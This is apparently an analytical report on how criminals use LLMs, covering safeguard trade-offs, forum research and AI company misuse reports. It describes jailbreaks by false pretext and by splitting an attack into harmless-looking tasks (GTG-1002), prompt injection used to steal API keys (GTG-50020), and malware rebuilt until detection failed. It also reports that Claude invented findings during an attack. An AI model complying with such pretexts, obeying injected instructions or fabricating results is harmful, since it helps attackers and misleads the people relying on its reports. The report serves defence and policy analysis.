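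Even shared rules for hosted models wouldn't affect the uncensored models that people run themselves. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

A filter on a new closed model therefore keeps its hacking abilities from most criminals for only several months. This delay can still be valuable, because organisations with access to Mythos 5 can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have a comparable model. The benefit depends on how quickly they work, and a shrinking gap leaves them less time. Those figures cover only hacking, so they don't show how long safeguards delay misuse in biology, where finding and fixing every weakness in advance isn't possible.

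### The cost to honest users

Strict filters also block legitimate users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and acknowledged that many users complained that its safeguards were too broad.

The margin can also limit the harm from a minor jailbreak, which may unlock only requests inside the margin and still fail on the dangerous ones. Anthropic considers requests inside the margin unlikely to do harm, and it classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor in this sense. But if Anthropic alone decides where the margin ends, it could excuse almost any jailbreak this way, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test the boundary.

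An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. Most people would hardly notice a rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. But people who work in chemistry or security will run into refusals far more often, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If these users move to a less careful provider, strict filters will also have driven away the company's best-informed customers.

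Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, and an attacker gets only what the older model would provide. Combined with verified access for specialists, this seems a better compromise than loosening the filters for everyone. It doesn't help independent researchers who need the stronger model and can't get into a verified-access programme.

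### What a company that uses LLMs can do

A company that builds on someone else's model can control its keys, its spending and what its applications are allowed to do, though it can't retrain the model or, if the model is hosted, add a probe to it. Poor control of keys, spending and permissions led to most of the large bills in the LLMjacking cases.

The cheapest protection is to make each key worth less to a thief. A key that works for only one application and has a low spending limit can't produce a million-dollar bill. Keys shouldn't appear in code or in unencrypted settings files on developers' computers. On a cloud platform, the company should turn off AI services it doesn't use and prevent ordinary accounts from enabling them or raising their own limits, since intruders have done both. It should also set an alert for sudden increases in use.

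A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server needs to protect the server with at least a password, because attackers may find an exposed one within hours. If the company relies on an open-weight filter, attackers can download a copy and practise on it. Adding a provider's hosted filter, or a second filter of a different kind, would make that practice less useful.

Attackers can also reach the model through the company's own chatbot, as the Chipotle project showed. Limiting the length and number of requests and filtering out questions unrelated to the business would each make the chatbot much less attractive to them. The company should also record which user sent each request. If a user tries to jailbreak the model, the attempt appears under the company's account, which the provider may suspend, and the company will need to show who was responsible.

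Agents need tighter limits than chatbots because no defence against prompt injection is reliable enough to be the only safeguard against a dangerous action. A company that deploys an agent can withhold tools the agent doesn't need, which would have limited the damage from hackerbot-claw's injection even if Claude had obeyed it. The company can also require a person to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

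A company choosing a model can compare independent security tests as well as price and quality. It can then test its finished application with a toolkit such as garak or PyRIT. A score for the model alone is only a rough guide, since adding tools changed how well attacks worked in Dou and Yang's tests. Buying from the provider or an authorised reseller also avoids the risks of a discount relay.

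## How far the tools and the trade have changed crime

People who say that AI has escalated cybercrime usually combine three claims: that more people can attack, that attackers can do more, and that each attack costs less. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a tool that halves the time an expert needs for an attack makes attacks cheaper without helping a beginner.

The best evidence on ordinary criminals comes from their forum posts, while most evidence of serious misuse comes from AI companies' reports on customers they caught.

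### The Cambridge study of cybercrime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) believe their paper, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, is the first study of how the cybercrime underground as a whole has adopted generative AI. The title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person uses automation to run a criminal business that used to need a gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use coding assistants but their businesses change little.

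The researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. An LLM picked the other 2,603 as relevant to coding or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads.

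The LLM's selection alone would have been misleading, because the prompt asked for discussions of AI coding and the LLM mostly found those. The other samples included more common uses. The 2026 update has less protection against this bias, since 548 of its 575 threads were selected by the LLM and only 27 came from the other two samples.

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Members mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these chatbots to learn or to build working tools. The self-described developers of one well-known chatbot, which ran on GPT-J, admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get similar results with a public jailbreak.

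Talk of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, while Red Security found that adverts for packaged AI services tripled in the year to October 2026. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two counts cover different forums and mostly different periods, and a seller can post many adverts without finding a customer.

Forum members turned instead to jailbreaking mainstream models, which was fairly easy at first. After late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some began sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which are slower and less capable but don't change. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough trouble and cost to hold back large-scale misuse, though people can get around them. Their conclusion is more convincing because they are openly critical of the AI industry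 and had little reason to flatter it.

### Whether more people can attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group claims the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025 and made it easier for people with little skill or money to become attackers. Rapid7 also thinks these tools reduce the skill attackers need, but it describes AI mainly as a productivity aid and says attackers haven't taken up fully autonomous hacking as expected.

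The forum study suggests the opposite. Members who praised AI coding could usually program already, and many were describing their day jobs or hobbies. They said a user has to know enough to spot the model's mistakes. Claude became popular for coding on the forums from January 2026, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that a lack of technical skill wasn't keeping many people out of cybercrime in the first place. A beginner can download a ready-made script or rent a service that carries out the attack, so he doesn't need the coding skill that an AI would provide.

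Anthropic has described some apparent exceptions. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. This one person tracked 42 target organisations, got inside at least 14, and built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement.

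Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In the hacktivist's campaign, one person did the work of a team, but Anthropic doesn't establish what the hacktivist could have done without Claude. In another case, two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates, but they were hardly beginners, since they were studying computing and communications engineering and one had been an intern at a security company.

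*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of a selected sample can't show that.

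The risk score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so someone who builds malware but never uses it can still score highly. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, a step that usually means the attacker has already broken in.

### Whether attackers can do more

The best-known case of serious misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

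The attackers built software around Claude Code. A person chose a target, and the software gave Claude small technical tasks such as scanning a network or testing a password. Claude ran ordinary open-source security tools and returned the results, which the software used to set the next task. People decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

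Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but doesn't explain how it weighed thousands of automated requests against one decision about what to steal. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to spend time checking its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

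The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence that AI can carry out much of a break-in, but the group's methods were familiar. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that it had found no evidence of its models giving attackers novel offensive capabilities, and said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster.

The evidence of new capabilities from 2026 is stronger. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, a criminal group used LLMs to find a flaw in a popular open-source administration tool and write an exploit that got past two-factor authentication. Google thinks it may have prevented a mass attack. It withheld the tool's name, so outsiders can't easily check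 the claim.

The Chinese-speaking group with the two students had Claude search network and security products for flaws around the clock. According to Anthropic, one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several new flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own lab. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until the products no longer did. This threatens defences that rely on recognising known malware, because attackers may be able to change it faster than defenders can update their detection.

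Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found no credible account of a forum member using an LLM to discover a new vulnerability. Both findings can be right if only skilled and determined groups have managed it so far. Anthropic found no entirely novel technique even in those groups' attacks. AI helped the groups find new flaws of familiar kinds and exploit them faster.

### Whether each attack costs less

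The evidence that the tools save attackers time and effort is better than the evidence for either of the other claims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In one example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack.

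Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. It found that one of them had collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic argues that saving this much labor makes it worthwhile to attack targets that used to offer too little profit. The number of attacks could then rise even if no single attack became more damaging.

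How much AI saves an attacker depends on how much of the crime's cost is technical work. If that share is *h*, and AI cuts the cost of the work by a fraction *s*, the total cost falls by a fraction *h* × *s*. In a hypothetical case where AI cuts technical costs by 90%, a fraudster who spends 20% of his budget on technical work saves 18% overall, while a hacking group that spends 80% saves 72%. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical work is a small part of most cybercrime, and that running the business, managing customers and turning stolen goods into cash matter more.

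OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams, other frauds and political influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people behind such operations typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several models. They still have to pay for and manage the rest of the operation.

Lower costs may not bring higher profits either. In the forum study, members mainly used AI for get-rich-quick schemes, such as filling websites with generated text to earn advertising money, selling generated ebooks and running romance scams. Many schemes that made money brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. From 2024, members complained that advertising income was falling, partly because people were asking chatbots questions instead of visiting websites. Some romance scammers said they were losing potential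 victims to AI companions.

By 2026, forum members were also reporting lower prices for software work. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. If every competitor saves the same amount, customers may get much of the saving, or it may disappear as more sellers compete for the same victims.

### Whether the attackers needed the exploit trade

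GTG-1002's operators got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. This is a jailbreak of the type that Yu and colleagues called "disguised intent", which people were using in 2023. The group automated its hacking, but Anthropic does not report that the group bought a jailbreak or ran an automated search for one. The simple pretext worked until the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the attack.

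Anthropic's later cases depended more on stolen access:

| Attackers | How they reached Claude | LLM exploits Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored group | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | False claim to be testing defences |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage group | Not described | None |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group that included students | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | None |
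| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Their own accounts and victims' API keys | Stolen keys |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking extortionist | Own keys, then an AI vendor's | Prompt injection and stolen keys |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | Exposed API keys found in public software packages | Stolen keys |

The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. In both cases, the attackers stole the keys themselves. Anthropic says that other criminals buy stolen keys from brokers, so the trade in access is more clearly linked to serious attacks than the trade in jailbreaks is.

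GTG-50020 came closest to automating an attack on LLM systems. The attacker used prompt injection to steal API keys for several companies' models, putting malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system that held the keys. From the same computers, the attacker tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the attacker bought the technique.

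Much fraud needs even less. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* says the operations in OpenAI's February report followed long-standing tactics, including romance scams and fake legal services. An ordinary account may be enough to write the messages and letters for these scams, and to do the general coding that forum members did with Claude.

The Google zero-day is harder to classify. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes Fortune's report that Google doesn't believe the group used Gemini. If that's right, Google would not normally have a record of the prompts. The attackers could have used a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight model.

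Even Anthropic, which can read the prompts an attacker sent to Claude, can't tell from its records whether the attacker wrote them, copied them from a forum or bought them privately.

### How far to trust the evidence

Hughes and colleagues argue that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat, and that AI companies generally don't release the data behind their reports. They also consider laboratory jailbreaks a poor guide to crime, because well-funded researchers can do things that ordinary criminals can't do or wouldn't find profitable. On GTG-1002, they cite a rebuttal that points to the campaign's high failure rate.

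Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is hard to check because it names no victims and gives no technical details that other security companies could search for. The newer cases are easier to check. Anthropic published the attackers' internet addresses or domains in several of them, and it points to a Microsoft report from July that describes the method GTG-20006 used to attack hotel guests. When Anthropic published its September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that nobody could verify such claims, which is too strong for these newer cases. But outsiders can't check how much of the work Claude did, because Anthropic holds the records.

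AI companies can have commercial reasons to reassure people about crime as well as to alarm them. Anthropic may benefit when people think its models are powerful, but it also has to admit that criminals used its product. OpenAI's more reassuring conclusion, that its models gave attackers nothing new, also suits the company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) claimed in May that attackers were moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. It drew partly on Mandiant's paid work for victims of break-ins, which gives Google direct knowledge of real attacks as well as a commercial interest in them.

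A more basic problem is how the companies choose their cases. Anthropic says that its September examples are notable rather than typical. They show what a capable attacker can do with Claude, but not how often attackers do it.

The forum study has the opposite weakness, because it covers many ordinary criminals but misses invitation-only groups and private conversations. Members who find a profitable method also have a reason to keep quiet. Sophos' *AI in the underground* warns that some criminals may avoid forum discussions and test AI in private. Anthropic doesn't discuss forum research in its accounts of these hacking cases, so it doesn't directly answer Hughes and colleagues' criticism.

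Hughes and colleagues respond to the problem of silence by arguing that successful methods usually create a market. If AI made novices into capable hackers, someone would be selling them guides and tools on the forums. This is a good argument about mass-market crime, but it doesn't apply to spies, who have no reason to sell their methods. It is also weaker if the sellers have moved to Telegram or Discord, which Hughes and colleagues accept may have happened.

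Other forum research broadly supports their findings. They cite an analysis of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which also found many attempts to jailbreak mainstream tools and little successful use of criminal chatbots. Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, and that sellers often used AI as a marketing label. But Sophos also saw more offers to hire or work with AI specialists from January 2026. These offers suggest that criminals saw enough value in AI to pay for expertise, and that the tools had not made that expertise unnecessary.

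None of these sources compares the number of successful crimes with what it would have been without AI. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Luu and Samuel that found more reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release. This comparison can't show that ChatGPT caused the increase, since many other things changed at the same time.

Prices might be a better test of whether safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for one image and $75 for 90. If mainstream models reliably refuse to make such images, customers have a reason to keep paying. If a popular model makes them for anyone who asks, as Grok did in early 2026, the price should collapse, even though the harm is likely to increase.
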